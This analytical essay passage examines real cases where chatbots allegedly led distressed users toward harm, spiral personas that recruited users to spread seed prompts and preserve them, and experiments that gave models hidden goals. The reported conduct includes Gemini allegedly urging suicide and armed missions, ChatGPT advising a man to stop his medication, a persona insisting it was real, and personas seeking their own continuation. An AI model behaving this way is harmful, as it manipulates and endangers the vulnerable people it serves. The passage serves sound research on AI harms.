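To compare such cases, we need the same facts about each: the person's state at the start, who introduced the aim, what the chatbot asked for, whether the person resisted, and what happened. We also need to know what the company says and the source of the account, because a judge's findings deserve more trust than a claim still disputed in court.

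### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Jonathan Gavalas was 36, lived in Jupiter, Florida, and ran the daily operations of his father's debt-relief company. In January 2025 his wife told him she wanted a divorce. According to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, he also faced a domestic violence charge over an altercation that night, and a few months later the couple stopped paying their mortgage. His father, Joel Gavalas, and the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, both say he had no known history of mental illness.

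In August 2025 he began using Google's Gemini for shopping advice, travel and video games. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Edelson as saying that the man also went to it "for some comfort". Wall Street Journal reporters reviewed the chat transcripts and found that early on he was upset about his wife and Gemini replied sympathetically, according to a Journal article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished.

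On August 12 he switched to Gemini Live, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud, and told it that it was "way too real". The next day Google gave Gemini a memory of past conversations, and two days after that he upgraded to a $250-a-month plan with a stronger model. Because these changes came within a few days of each other, nobody can tell from this case which of them mattered. According to NDTV, he and Gemini once exchanged more than 1,000 messages in a day.

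The family's lawyers allege that Gemini took on a persona that Gavalas "had never requested or initiated" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, 2026). It allegedly called him its husband and king, and talked as though it were deflecting asteroids from the Earth. In the transcripts, his own part in creating the fiction looks larger. According to the Journal's article in To Vima, he named the chatbot Xia and discussed with it whether AI could be sentient. (AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* says the chatbot named itself, but the Journal's reporters had read the logs.) NDTV, also drawing on the logs, reports that he repeatedly steered the conversation back into the fiction and that Gemini often followed, but also that Gemini cast him as a "spy" helping it navigate the human world.

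He seems to have helped build the character and keep the story going, but in all of these accounts the missions came from Gemini.

Angelo (2026) reports that by September, Gavalas allegedly believed that Gemini was a "fully-sentient artificial super intelligence" and that he had been chosen to help it. Gemini told him that it needed a robotic body for them to be together. On September 29, the lawyers allege, it sent him to a storage facility near Miami International Airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, and told him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and leave no witnesses. He went there armed, but no truck came. On October 1, it allegedly sent him back to the same building to fetch a medical mannequin. The door code it gave him didn't work, and it told him to withdraw.

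The building was real, and Edelson argues in the Journal's article that this made everything else more believable, since an empty lot might have shown Gavalas that he was in a fantasy. Human storytellers seldom create this danger by accident, but a model that has learned real addresses and company names can put them into a plot as easily as invented ones.

Gemini also allegedly told Gavalas that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset, according to the Miami Herald. He and his father worked together every day and often made pizza on Sundays. In late September Gavalas abruptly quit the family company. We can't tell whether the claim about his father was the reason, but an accusation like this could turn someone against their relatives, as a recruiter does, and faster than pleasant conversation that merely takes up their evenings.

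In a parallel case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in 2025. His chatbot had claimed to find hidden messages in a food receipt and suggested that his mother was protecting a surveillance asset. O'Brien reports that Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at her.

At one point, Gavalas asked Gemini whether this was a role-playing experience. According to the complaint, it answered no. After the second mission failed, Gemini allegedly told him that they could now be together only if he died. He wrote that he was terrified, and he worried about what his death would do to his family. The lawyers allege that Gemini kept encouraging him and suggested that he leave letters and videos. He died by suicide on October 2, about two months after he started using Gemini.

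Google has offered its sympathies to Gavalas's family and says that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, though its models "are not perfect". It adds that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times. A Google representative described the conversation as fantasy role-play.

The transcripts partly support this. NDTV reports that Gemini tried to intervene at least 12 times. The Journal's reporters found that it reminded him several times that it was a language model taking part in fiction, and at other times tried to end the conversation. In their last exchange, it directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times. But the story resumed after the reminders, and earlier on that last day Gemini had spoken of the two of them and "the finish line". Gemini could therefore have both referred him to help and encouraged him. Someone in his state,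 told by the same chatbot that it was only a program and that it was waiting for him, could believe whichever he preferred.

Google's description of the conversation as role-play would explain why Gemini stayed in character, but it is a weak defence of the answer Gemini allegedly gave when the user asked whether it was role-play. Someone who asks that has stepped out of the role-play, at least for a moment, and needs an out-of-character answer.

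The lawyers also allege that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted it. This is hard to interpret without knowing what a flag does. It may be a label that software attaches to a message and no person ever reads. Edelson himself told O'Brien that it was unclear whether human reviewers had seen the most alarming conversations. Wisner Baum's *Gemini Lawsuit Against Google for Mental Health Harm & Suicide*, a page the law firm uses to seek clients, says the complaint also alleges that Gemini's self-harm detection never triggered. If both allegations are right, the flags and the self-harm detection were probably separate systems, and the flags led to no action.

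**Where the lawsuit stands.** Joel Gavalas found the chat logs, about 2,000 printed pages, on his son's computer two weeks after the death. On March 4, 2026, he sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in federal court in San Jose, California, for wrongful death and product liability. Google asked the court to dismiss the case. The family's lawyers responded in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that the First Amendment doesn't protect a defective product just because it imitates language (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). In mid-July Google replied that nobody can bring an injury claim over a "hazard" found in the words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose model (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026).

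A court deciding a motion like this assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. So a decision either way would not establish what Gemini said or why Gavalas acted.

### Did Gemini choose the missions?

If the allegations are accurate, the chatbot sent Gavalas to a storage facility, which Google had no conceivable reason to want. He was using a general assistant, not a character that someone had written and might have used to promote a cause. He might have asked for a spy story, and someone would have to read all 2,000 pages to find out, but if he didn't ask for real errands, the AI chose them.

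IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that the complaint accuses Google of designing Gemini to exploit emotional vulnerability in order to maximise engagement. According to the Miami Herald, the complaint also says Gemini was optimised to follow instructions and stay in character at the expense of safety. If the complaint is right, Google's goal was to keep Gavalas talking, and the missions were what the model happened to generate in pursuit of that goal. Both explanations could be true, and a company could stop designing for engagement but still have a model that stays in character when doing so is unsafe.

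The alleged aim stayed the same after two failures. When no robot arrived, Gemini proposed a mannequin, and when the user couldn't get the mannequin, it proposed that he join it. All of this happened within one story about two lovers kept apart, so, as with the lighthouse spirit, we can't tell whether Gemini was pursuing a lasting goal by different means or just continuing the story.

The complaint describes most of the recruiter's sequence, including the crisis, the rapport, the distrust of relatives, the hidden war that explains everything and the special role. The step from small requests to larger ones fits badly, because the first big mission might have killed strangers and the second was to collect a mannequin. Lawyers wrote the complaint to persuade a court, and a story of steady decline is more persuasive than 2,000 pages in which a chatbot keeps breaking character and resuming the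 role. The Miami Herald notes that the complaint does not provide full transcripts or context.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He surrendered, and nobody was hurt. Because he pleaded guilty and a judge sentenced him in public, the evidence for this case is better than for any other here.

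The court heard that Chail had been lonely, depressed and suicidal. In early December he had joined Replika and created a chatbot girlfriend called Sarai, with whom he exchanged more than 5,000 messages. In messages read out by prosecutors, he told Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise", and it later told him that he could do it.

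Chail came up with the plan himself. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians, and he had tried to get jobs in the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police to get closer to the royal family. Mr Justice Hilliard, who sentenced him to nine years, starting in a secure hospital, found that he had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Sarai, the chatbot, did not have to overcome any refusal from Chail. It gave him the approval he wanted for something he already meant to do.

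This is amplification in nearly its purest form, and it came close to killing someone. A rule that only caught goals introduced by the chatbot would have let every one of Sarai's known replies through. What she might have added is harder to judge. Chail seems to have believed that he and Sarai would be united after death, which gave him something to look forward to beyond revenge, and it would take the full log to see which of them suggested it. The prosecution was against Chail alone, so Luka, the company behind Replika, never had to answer for Sarai's messages in court. (The mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada raises the related question of when a company should report a user's plans to the police.)

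### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook in New Jersey, had never fully recovered from a stroke and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. In March 2025 he packed a suitcase to visit a friend in New York. His wife was alarmed, because he no longer knew anyone there. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of it, and the family called the police, but he left that evening. While hurrying to catch a train he fell and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

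The friend was "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta created for its Messenger app. Jeff Horwitz reported the story for Reuters in August 2025. The family gave him the complete transcript, which was only about a thousand words long, so the aim can be followed almost line by line.

Wongbandue raised the idea of a visit when he addressed Billie as a sister and said that she should come and see him. Billie asked whether he was hinting at something more than a sisterly sleepover, and later offered to travel to New Jersey that weekend. He suggested that he could go to her instead. Billie then gave him a street address and a door code and asked whether to greet him with a hug or a kiss. During the conversation, he mentioned his stroke and said that he was confused. Billie told him repeatedly that she was real.

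Wongbandue was the first to mention meeting, but he proposed that a sister visit, and he ended up setting out alone for a romantic meeting at an address where no such woman lived. The chatbot introduced the romance, gave him the address and assured him that Billie was real. An aim can change so much during a conversation that its first mention is weak evidence of who is responsible for its final form, so anyone coding these logs should record each change as well as the first mention.

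An operator goal is most plausible in this case because Meta wrote the persona. A flirtatious character may well keep people chatting, but a company that wants people to stay in its app gains nothing when a user leaves to catch a train. Horwitz did not report any instruction telling Billie to arrange meetings. He found that Meta's internal standards did not restrict its chatbots from telling users that they were talking to a real person, or from proposing to meet. The model seems to have generated the invitation while playing a role Meta had given it, under rules that allowed such invitations.

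A notice at the top of the chat said AI had generated the messages, but the first few messages pushed it off the screen. Meta declined to comment on the death. It told Reuters only that Billie was not Kendall Jenner, the celebrity who had helped launch the character, and did not claim to be her.

### Eugene Torres and ChatGPT

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal questions until May 2025, when he asked it about the theory that we live in a simulation. He had recently been through a difficult breakup. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. Kashmir Hill, who reported the case in *The New York Times* that June, interviewed him and obtained his transcript of about 2,000 pages.

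Torres raised the theory himself, but ChatGPT reportedly gave him a role in it, telling him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within. When he asked how to escape, it told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and have minimal contact with other people, and he did. It also told him that he could survive something that would have killed him if he fully believed he could.

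Eventually Torres became suspicious and accused ChatGPT of lying. It agreed, said that it had manipulated him, and claimed to have done the same to twelve other people. Then it gave him the new task of exposing the deception by alerting OpenAI and the press. Torres wrote to Hill. When her article appeared, he still believed a version of the story in which he had a duty to protect an AI that had become moral.

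His challenge was the closest he came to refusing in this case, and it changed the mission without ending it. Sycophancy explains this quite well. He accused the chatbot of manipulation, so it confessed, in the same grand style as before, and gave him another important job. The same might happen to Daniel if he accused his chatbot of inventing the nurse's crime. It could apologise, and then tell him that other families needed to hear about it.

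The model is the most likely source of this aim, because users with different preoccupations reported the same instruction. Hill and other technology reporters had been receiving messages similar to Torres's from other people, who said that ChatGPT had told them to get in touch. Torres himself is a less likely source, although somebody who thinks he has been deceived may well want to tell a journalist. We can be fairly sure that OpenAI didn't build in the aim, since no company wants its product to send customers to *The New York Times* with complaints about it. Chatbot personas that prompt users to spread them are a related pattern.

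OpenAI told Hill that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce or amplify "existing, negative behavior". That description fits Chail's case, which involved a different company's product, but not the case of the accountant who was told he was a Breaker.

### A 13-year-old and a school laptop

A lawsuit from November 2026 alleges that Gemini coached a 13-year-old girl to hide her distress from her family. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's own lawyers, the girl, whom they call Emma, began heavily using Gemini on a school-issued laptop in December 2025, after it appeared in Google search without her looking for it. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The lawyers also allege that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe psychological disorders and helped her plan her suicide. They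 say that nobody at her school or at home received an alert.

Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes the suit as a product liability case brought by the teenager's parents, a North Carolina couple. The public information so far is mostly one side's account, and it leaves open who first mentioned hiding anything. A teenager might well ask how to keep something from her mother, in which case this would be amplification of her own goal. If Gemini suggested it, the aim was the chatbot's and was especially harmful, because it kept away the people most likely to notice the other aims.

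The lawyers describe Emma as active and well adjusted beforehand. If they're right, a chatbot can do this to someone who was not in distress at the start. But Emma was hiding her distress in March, so she may have been hiding some in December too, and her parents would have had difficulty knowing.

### The cases side by side

The table applies the four questions from Daniel's case. The entries for Gavalas and Emma depend on allegations.

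| Case | Who introduced the aim? | Did the chatbot press after a refusal? | Whom did the aim serve? | Would the user endorse it when calm and informed? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalas, Gemini | Gemini, in a story he helped to sustain | Yes, through his fear and doubts | Nobody real, though long conversations may have served Google | Almost certainly not | Complaint, and press reports on the logs |
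| Chail, Replika | Chail | He never refused | His own wish for revenge | Probably not | Guilty plea, messages read in court, judge's findings |
| Wongbandue, Meta | He raised a visit, and the persona made it a romantic meeting and gave an address | No clear refusal, though his family objected | Nobody, though flirting may have served Meta | No, since the woman did not exist | Full transcript given to a reporter |
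| Torres, ChatGPT | ChatGPT, after he accused it of lying | It replaced one mission with another | Not OpenAI, and perhaps other users | Unclear, as he still believed in the mission | Transcript and interview |
| Emma, Gemini | Disputed or unknown | Unknown | Nobody | Almost certainly not | Complaint |

These cases differ from the advice about Daniel's chest pains in the endorsement column, because most of these tasks make no sense to anyone who knows the facts. In most of the cases, the person acted on a false belief about what the chatbot was, and Wongbandue made his journey entirely because of that belief.

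The column on refusals is the least informative. Only Gavalas clearly objected and met with more pressure, and the evidence for this is a complaint. These cases are therefore stronger evidence that chatbots introduce aims than that they override people who say no. In a long conversation, users may seldom refuse, because by the time the model proposes anything drastic they have already accepted the story that makes the proposal seem reasonable.

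### How these cases came to light

Torres's case is public because ChatGPT told him to contact the press. If it had given him a household chore instead, nobody outside his family would have heard about it. The other cases became public through a death, a crime or a lawsuit, and in each one somebody had kept the messages. Joel Gavalas found his son's messages when he happened to search his son's computer.

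This kind of selection makes the behaviour look more harmful than it is. A user who dismisses a mission and closes the app doesn't sue, and neither does one who follows a chatbot's suggestion to call an old friend and enjoys the conversation. We see the cases in which people obeyed and the task ended badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often people obey or how often obeying does harm.

Some serious incidents also never become public. Families may not know that a chatbot was involved, and many people delete their conversations or die without anyone else having their password. We can't tell from the known cases what share becomes public. If one in ten incidents does, five known cases would imply about 50 in total, and if one in 10,000 does, they would imply 50,000.

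These cases are probably also unrepresentative in how often the chatbot, rather than the user, came up with the idea. A lawyer suing an AI company has good reason to choose a client whose chatbot came up with the dangerous idea. Reporters have a similar preference, because a chatbot that invents a mission makes a better story than one that agrees with a user's existing grudge. In the far larger and less selected set of conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, amplification was the usual pattern.

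The Wongbandue case is well documented, and its transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can turn a confused man's friendly remark into a journey, whether or not the claims in the Gavalas complaint are true. To find out how often this happens, researchers would need a random sample of long conversations with people in distress, including the great majority in which the chatbot made ordinary suggestions, such as drinking some water and going to bed early.

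## Chatbot personas that enlist users to spread them

Other people besides Eugene Torres had chatbots that pushed for publicity. In the spring of 2025, Reddit users began announcing that their chatbots had woken up, often in posts the chatbots had written. Some of these chatbots got their users to help wake other chatbots.

For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She searched by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the work. She calls the chatbot characters "spiral personas" because so many of them were preoccupied with spirals, which they treated as a symbol of self-awareness and of unity among AIs. She was first looking for psychosis, but most of the people she found had not broken with reality so completely, and some seemed no worse off.

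Lopez worked alone, so we don't know whether a second reader would have chosen the same cases. She also worked from public posts, so her sample leaves out anyone who talked to such a persona without posting about it.

### From awakening to project

Lopez describes the pattern month by month, though she warns that the stages varied in timing and order. In April 2025, someone who may not have posted for years reports that a chatbot has awakened. In May the user introduces the persona to several forums about AI sentience, posting a long statement by the persona after a brief preamble. The two now sign their posts together and call themselves a "dyad", and the user posts less and less about their old interests. In June they start a project. By July the user may be writing almost nothing, and two personas may hold long conversations through users who copy messages between them. "We are being used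 as copy and paste bots", wrote one user quoted in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up that Lopez published in March 2026.

The projects took a few forms, and many users combined them:

- spreading "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots
- saving a description of one persona, so that it could continue in a new chat or on another company's model
- setting up a forum, chat server or website for believers
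- publishing manifestos, often in the hope that future models would train on them
- campaigning for AI rights, above all for memory that lasts beyond a single chat

About 30% of the cases progressed to a project, according to CivAI. Lopez considers this a high rate for something that takes so much effort. But she could only find people who were already posting about their chatbots, and they were probably more enthusiastic than most users.

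### Who took part

The strongest predictors seemed to Lopez to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, an interest in mysticism, and having a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury. She was surprised that sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to matter. But she had no comparison group, and people who post in forums about awakened AI may well be more interested in mysticism and psychedelics than other ChatGPT users, even if no persona has ever asked them for anything.

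She also had no measure of how people were doing beforehand. An account that goes quiet in 2022 and returns in 2025 posting heavily about a chatbot could belong to someone who is grieving or to someone who has simply bought a subscription. Her cases may show steering, but they can't show whether distress made it easier. One commenter on her post began studying these personas out of curiosity, then got caught up with one from April to late June. This person was short of sleep because of work, barely ate, bought stacks of books on the occult, and later largely accepted another commenter's suggestion that the episode had been mania.

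Estimates of the total number of cases are rough. Lopez first guessed between 2,000 and the tens of thousands, and TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives her later figure of about 10,000 at one point in 2025. If all 10,000 were ChatGPT users, they would be about one in 80,000 of its weekly users.

### Whose idea was it?

OpenAI had no obvious reason to want its customers to post about spirals, and most of the users had shown no previous interest in doing so. People with very different backgrounds arrived at the same themes, and some were upset to find that insights they had reached with their chatbot were already online under another name. As with the messages that Torres and others sent to reporters, this suggests that the themes came from the model or from texts that users passed around.

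Suppose the lighthouse spirit asks Daniel to post its story so that other people can light lamps of their own. The model may have generated this request itself. But if Daniel began the game by pasting in a prompt from a forum, the request may have been in that prompt, in which case the goal came from a third party. That third party may have been another user posting what a different chatbot wrote.

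In the few transcripts that Lopez found, the user had often started with a seed. Her follow-up suggests instead that the personas usually appeared spontaneously and that GPT-4o took up the themes with little encouragement. She also got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ends in August 2024, months before the spiral posts began, so at least one model had the tendency without learning it from those posts. But she induced that persona deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often one would appear spontaneously.

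Users also contributed without meaning to. The Verge, as summarised by TechRepublic, traced many cases to long, personal conversations in which the user began asking the chatbot about its identity. Lu and colleagues saw models drift from their normal character under the same conditions.

Lopez found only one transcript that seemed to show the whole sequence of events. In it, a seed immediately brought out a persona, which she thinks manipulated a man into starting a project, apparently to spread more seeds. She says saved instructions or earlier chats might have shaped what the model wrote even in this case.

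### Friend, parasite or foe

Lopez offers three interpretations of the personas and thinks more than one could be true. They may be friends who want company, a purpose and some continuity, and can get them only through the user. They may be parasites. Or they may be foes who know they are too weak to seize power and are preparing for later models by gathering followers and getting their ideas into training data.

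She defines a persona as a parasite if it harms the user and also gets the user to help it reproduce. She thinks most of the personas she saw qualify, mainly because they reinforced false beliefs, including users' inflated sense of their own importance. A persona can meet this definition without having a plan.

She thinks parasitism without intent is the most likely explanation. Many users wanted to see a chatbot wake up and to show others when one seemed to. They post the words of a persona that satisfies this wish all over Reddit, but a conversation about gardening usually stays in the chat. The personas' schemes for replacing civilisation also struck her as silly and little concerned with realism, which would be surprising from a serious adversary. She admits that many cases do look like the deliberate work of an agent, citing how many users converged on the same themes. But a shared habit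 in the model would produce the same convergence whether or not anything in it aimed to gain followers.

In a comment on the post, the blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Lopez had left out the users' reasons. Someone who believes that a sentient being is in trouble will naturally post strange texts if that seems to help. This altruism may be misguided, but the users are helping willingly, which hosts don't usually do for parasites. Nostalgebraist compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as an infectious text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud to each other, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

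Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity moved many users, but said this has no bearing on whether the persona is a parasite, since an ant infected with the cordyceps fungus might also feel wonderful and want to share the feeling. She also thought users were enjoying a self-importance that the chatbot had created and encouraged. Another commenter asked how she knew the users hadn't felt self-important already. This is hard to tell from the posts, because they mostly begin after the persona has appeared.

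The objection explains why people help, but not how they came to believe that someone needed help. If Daniel has always thought that machines might suffer, the spirit only gives him someone to be kind to, which is close to amplification. But if it convinces him over a week of bad nights that it is suffering, that belief is part of the steering, which works because he is kind. At least one user would not have endorsed the result. CivAI quotes a Reddit post in which the user apologises for everything they had claimed while under the chatbot's influence.

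### Is the text spreading itself?

In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the parasite is a replicating pattern of text that can live in both people and models, and that the persona is a symptom of it, as a cough is a symptom of a virus. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind and still belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people, so users cannot judge the risk by how kind the persona is.

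Biologists find that the way a parasite travels affects how much harm it can afford to do, and Douglas applies this to chatbots.

| How the pattern travels | What it needs from the user | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | To keep coming back | Lower |
| Posts that win over other people | To function long enough to post | Higher |
| Text that ends up in a later model's training data | To upload it once | Potentially the highest |
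| Messages between AIs | Nothing, once humans drop out | Unclear, with no pressure to spare humans |

Douglas draws four predictions from the comparison. Distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to one route of spread and one kind of audience. Features that help a persona survive or spread, such as seeking continuity and recruiting users, should persist, while decorative ones such as the spirals change. If companies train against these personas, subtler ones should replace them within months. Cases should split into many mild ones and some severe ones, with fewer in between, though Douglas is least sure of this prediction. Douglas also lists reasons the comparison might fail, including that texts can recombine far more freely than genes and that companies can change the environment at any time.

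Douglas proposed checking the first prediction in late 2026, and said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform then, that would count against strong selection. The evidence so far gives the prediction little support. In August 2026 TechRepublic still described the same mixture of consciousness, AI rights and the Spiral, and about half of the accounts that Lopez first recorded were still devoted to it. This is a weak test, because people who search for spirals could easily miss a strain that had dropped them.

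Epidemiologists distinguish outbreaks that pass from person to person from those with a common source, such as a contaminated well, and timing can help tell them apart. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, then a trickle, then a sudden rise at the start of April. That was weeks before the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew, so she suspects an earlier GPT-4o update, on March 27. Another possible cause is ChatGPT's memory of past chats, which many users credit, but that feature arrived on April 10, slightly after the rise began. Posting slowed after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, and according to The Verge it fell sharply after the final withdrawal in February 2026.

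The personas seem to have depended more on GPT-4o than on spreading from user to user. Seeds can work on other models, and about half of Lopez's attempts with them succeeded on GPT-5, so a text that spread well by itself should have survived the loss of one model more easily. Few people may have seen the posts. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on The Verge's report, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. The August decline is harder to interpret than the February one, because GPT-4o was back within days.

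### The campaign to bring back GPT-4o

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because users demanded it. When the company made GPT-5 the default and cut most people off from the older model, thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, The Decoder reports. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and some very dark periods. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would return.

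If GPT-4o had asked users to call for its return, it would be the largest known case of a chatbot enlisting its users. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" described receiving messages that begged for the model's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Lopez at first thought the model had inspired such devotion by luck, but later became less sure.

But a letter written by GPT-4o may still have been the user's idea. People ask ChatGPT to write complaints to their landlords, and GPT-4o's most devoted users probably had its help with their letters too. Most of them had also lost access to the model by the time the August protest began, so it could hardly have organised the protest that week, though its earlier messages might have described a strong fear of disappearing.

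Users had many reasons of their own to protest the loss of GPT-4o. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made on X over nine days, and found people grieving as they would for a dead friend, according to The Decoder. Others had built the model into their work, and having no choice about losing it helped turn private complaints into a joint protest. OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o partly because some paying customers needed more time to move creative work and other tasks to a new model. People also protest changes to products that can't persuade them to, as they did when Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985.

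The model had more opportunity to influence the second campaign. OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which left users two weeks to discuss the retirement with the chatbot itself. Even so, the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) mostly reads like a consumer complaint about broken promises and short notice. The campaigners' own analysis of posts, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), lists a trusted relationship as the most common reason for keeping the model, at 36%. The next most common reason it reports is the failure of substitutes. A plea on OpenAI's developer forum, *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, sounds more like the spiral personas, since it asks the company to preserve "a living identity". None of these documents shows who first suggested protesting.

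Researchers could learn more by telling GPT-4o and a less beloved model that their company was about to retire them. They would do this in conversations with simulated users who showed no interest in protesting, and count how often each model proposed a protest. For now, users' attachment to GPT-4o explains most of the campaign well enough, though the model often wrote protest messages for users and may occasionally have prompted them to protest.

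Either way, the model stayed available for another six months. A company that keeps the models users campaign to save will tend to keep those that users get attached to, even if no model ever prompts users to help it.

### Small faiths and paid ones

Tom Pollak, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the review that proposed the "amplification spiral", worries that his profession pays too much attention to the few users who become delusional. Pollak (2026) describes each pairing of a person and a chatbot as an echo chamber for two, with its own standards of truth, and imagines a society with millions of them. He says that much of this is speculation. He also thinks chatbots give people the impression that new ideas are their own, so people overestimate how much they are steering. If he is right, users who say that a project was their own idea may be sincerely mistaken, and surveys would understate the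 chatbot's influence.

In *Spiralware*, Pollak expects many private "microcults" of one person and one chatbot, and also larger ones in which an influencer sells followers a chatbot version of a guru. The second kind already exists. Pollak recounts that in early 2025 Robert Edward Grant, a mystic with about 700,000 Instagram followers, launched a customised ChatGPT called The Architect, which became a premium feature on a streaming service within 18 months. The essay also surveys dozens of products designed to bring about spiritual change. One offers conversations with Krishna, Jesus and Buddha, is aimed at people struggling with addiction, money or broken relationships, and is advertised as costing less than a therapy session. Another, Ask The Goddess, tells users that it makes no predictions and that its answers are symbolic. These products mostly serve their operators' goals rather than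 goals the AI has chosen, and Pollak adds that nobody yet has systematic data on their effects.

A group that honours the recruit seemed the hardest thing for a chatbot to replace, but the spiral forums partly provide one. Gizmodo quotes one community's welcome to "those who've crossed an invisible line in dialogue", and personas often call their users "Flamebearer". But much of the praise there comes from other people's chatbots. Grant's followers come closer to having the contact with fellow believers that the West Coast converts needed. In May 2026 he led a paid pilgrimage around Britain. At Stonehenge, they gathered among the stones while someone held up a phone so that The Architect could speak.

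## Experiments on how far chatbots can move people

Pollak thinks chatbots leave people believing that new ideas are their own. If so, researchers would learn little by asking users who was steering. They can instead give a chatbot an aim hidden from its users, then compare those users' choices with the choices of people whose chatbot had no such aim. Such experiments measure how well a chatbot can pursue an assigned goal, but not how often it would come up with a goal of its own.

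### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to Daniel's situation. The researchers asked 233 adults to choose between four ways of handling a problem. Half made shopping decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. The others dealt with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. One option was always sensible, and the other three were harmful, such as withdrawing from the friend or taking all the blame. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

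Some people got a neutral version of GPT-4o that tried to help them. Others got a version that earned 100 points for making them prefer one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the sensible one. A third version had the same scoring and a list of manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

On emotional problems, people shifted toward a harmful option 42% of the time with the manipulative version and 13% of the time with the neutral one. For shopping, the figures were 61% and 28%. The list of tactics made almost no difference, so a hidden objective was enough to shift people's choices. Few people seemed to notice. When asked for their impressions of the chatbot that advised them on emotional problems, fewer than a tenth of those who got the manipulative version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. That group called the chatbot helpful about as often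 as the neutral group did.

But participants imagined themselves in situations the researchers had written, rather than discussing their own problems. People may accept bad advice about a fictional friend more casually than they would about their father. The researchers also measured preferences only once after the conversation, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine larger experiments by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one side. One version of the instructions also required manipulative tactics, and another prohibited deceiving people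 or inventing misinformation. Afterwards, people could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

Compared with the cards, Gemini influenced people most on investments and least on supplements. In the supplement experiments, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. A chatbot's influence in one setting therefore does not reliably predict its influence in another. The researchers list mental health, companionship and romance among the settings still to study.

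### Manipulating often and manipulating well

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, how often a model tries to manipulate people, from efficacy, how much it changes what people believe or do. To measure propensity, they had another model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. Gemini used at least one tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only the hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy or their willingness to act. In the other experiments, the instruction to manipulate made the model more effective on a few measures but made no clear difference on most.

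Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move in Gemini's direction if it had appealed to their guilt or fear, and more likely if it had disparaged other people or made them distrust their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and the causation could run the other way, since a model might appeal to guilt only after someone resists. Still, recruiters also encourage distrust of outsiders, so the finding about distrust deserves a proper test.

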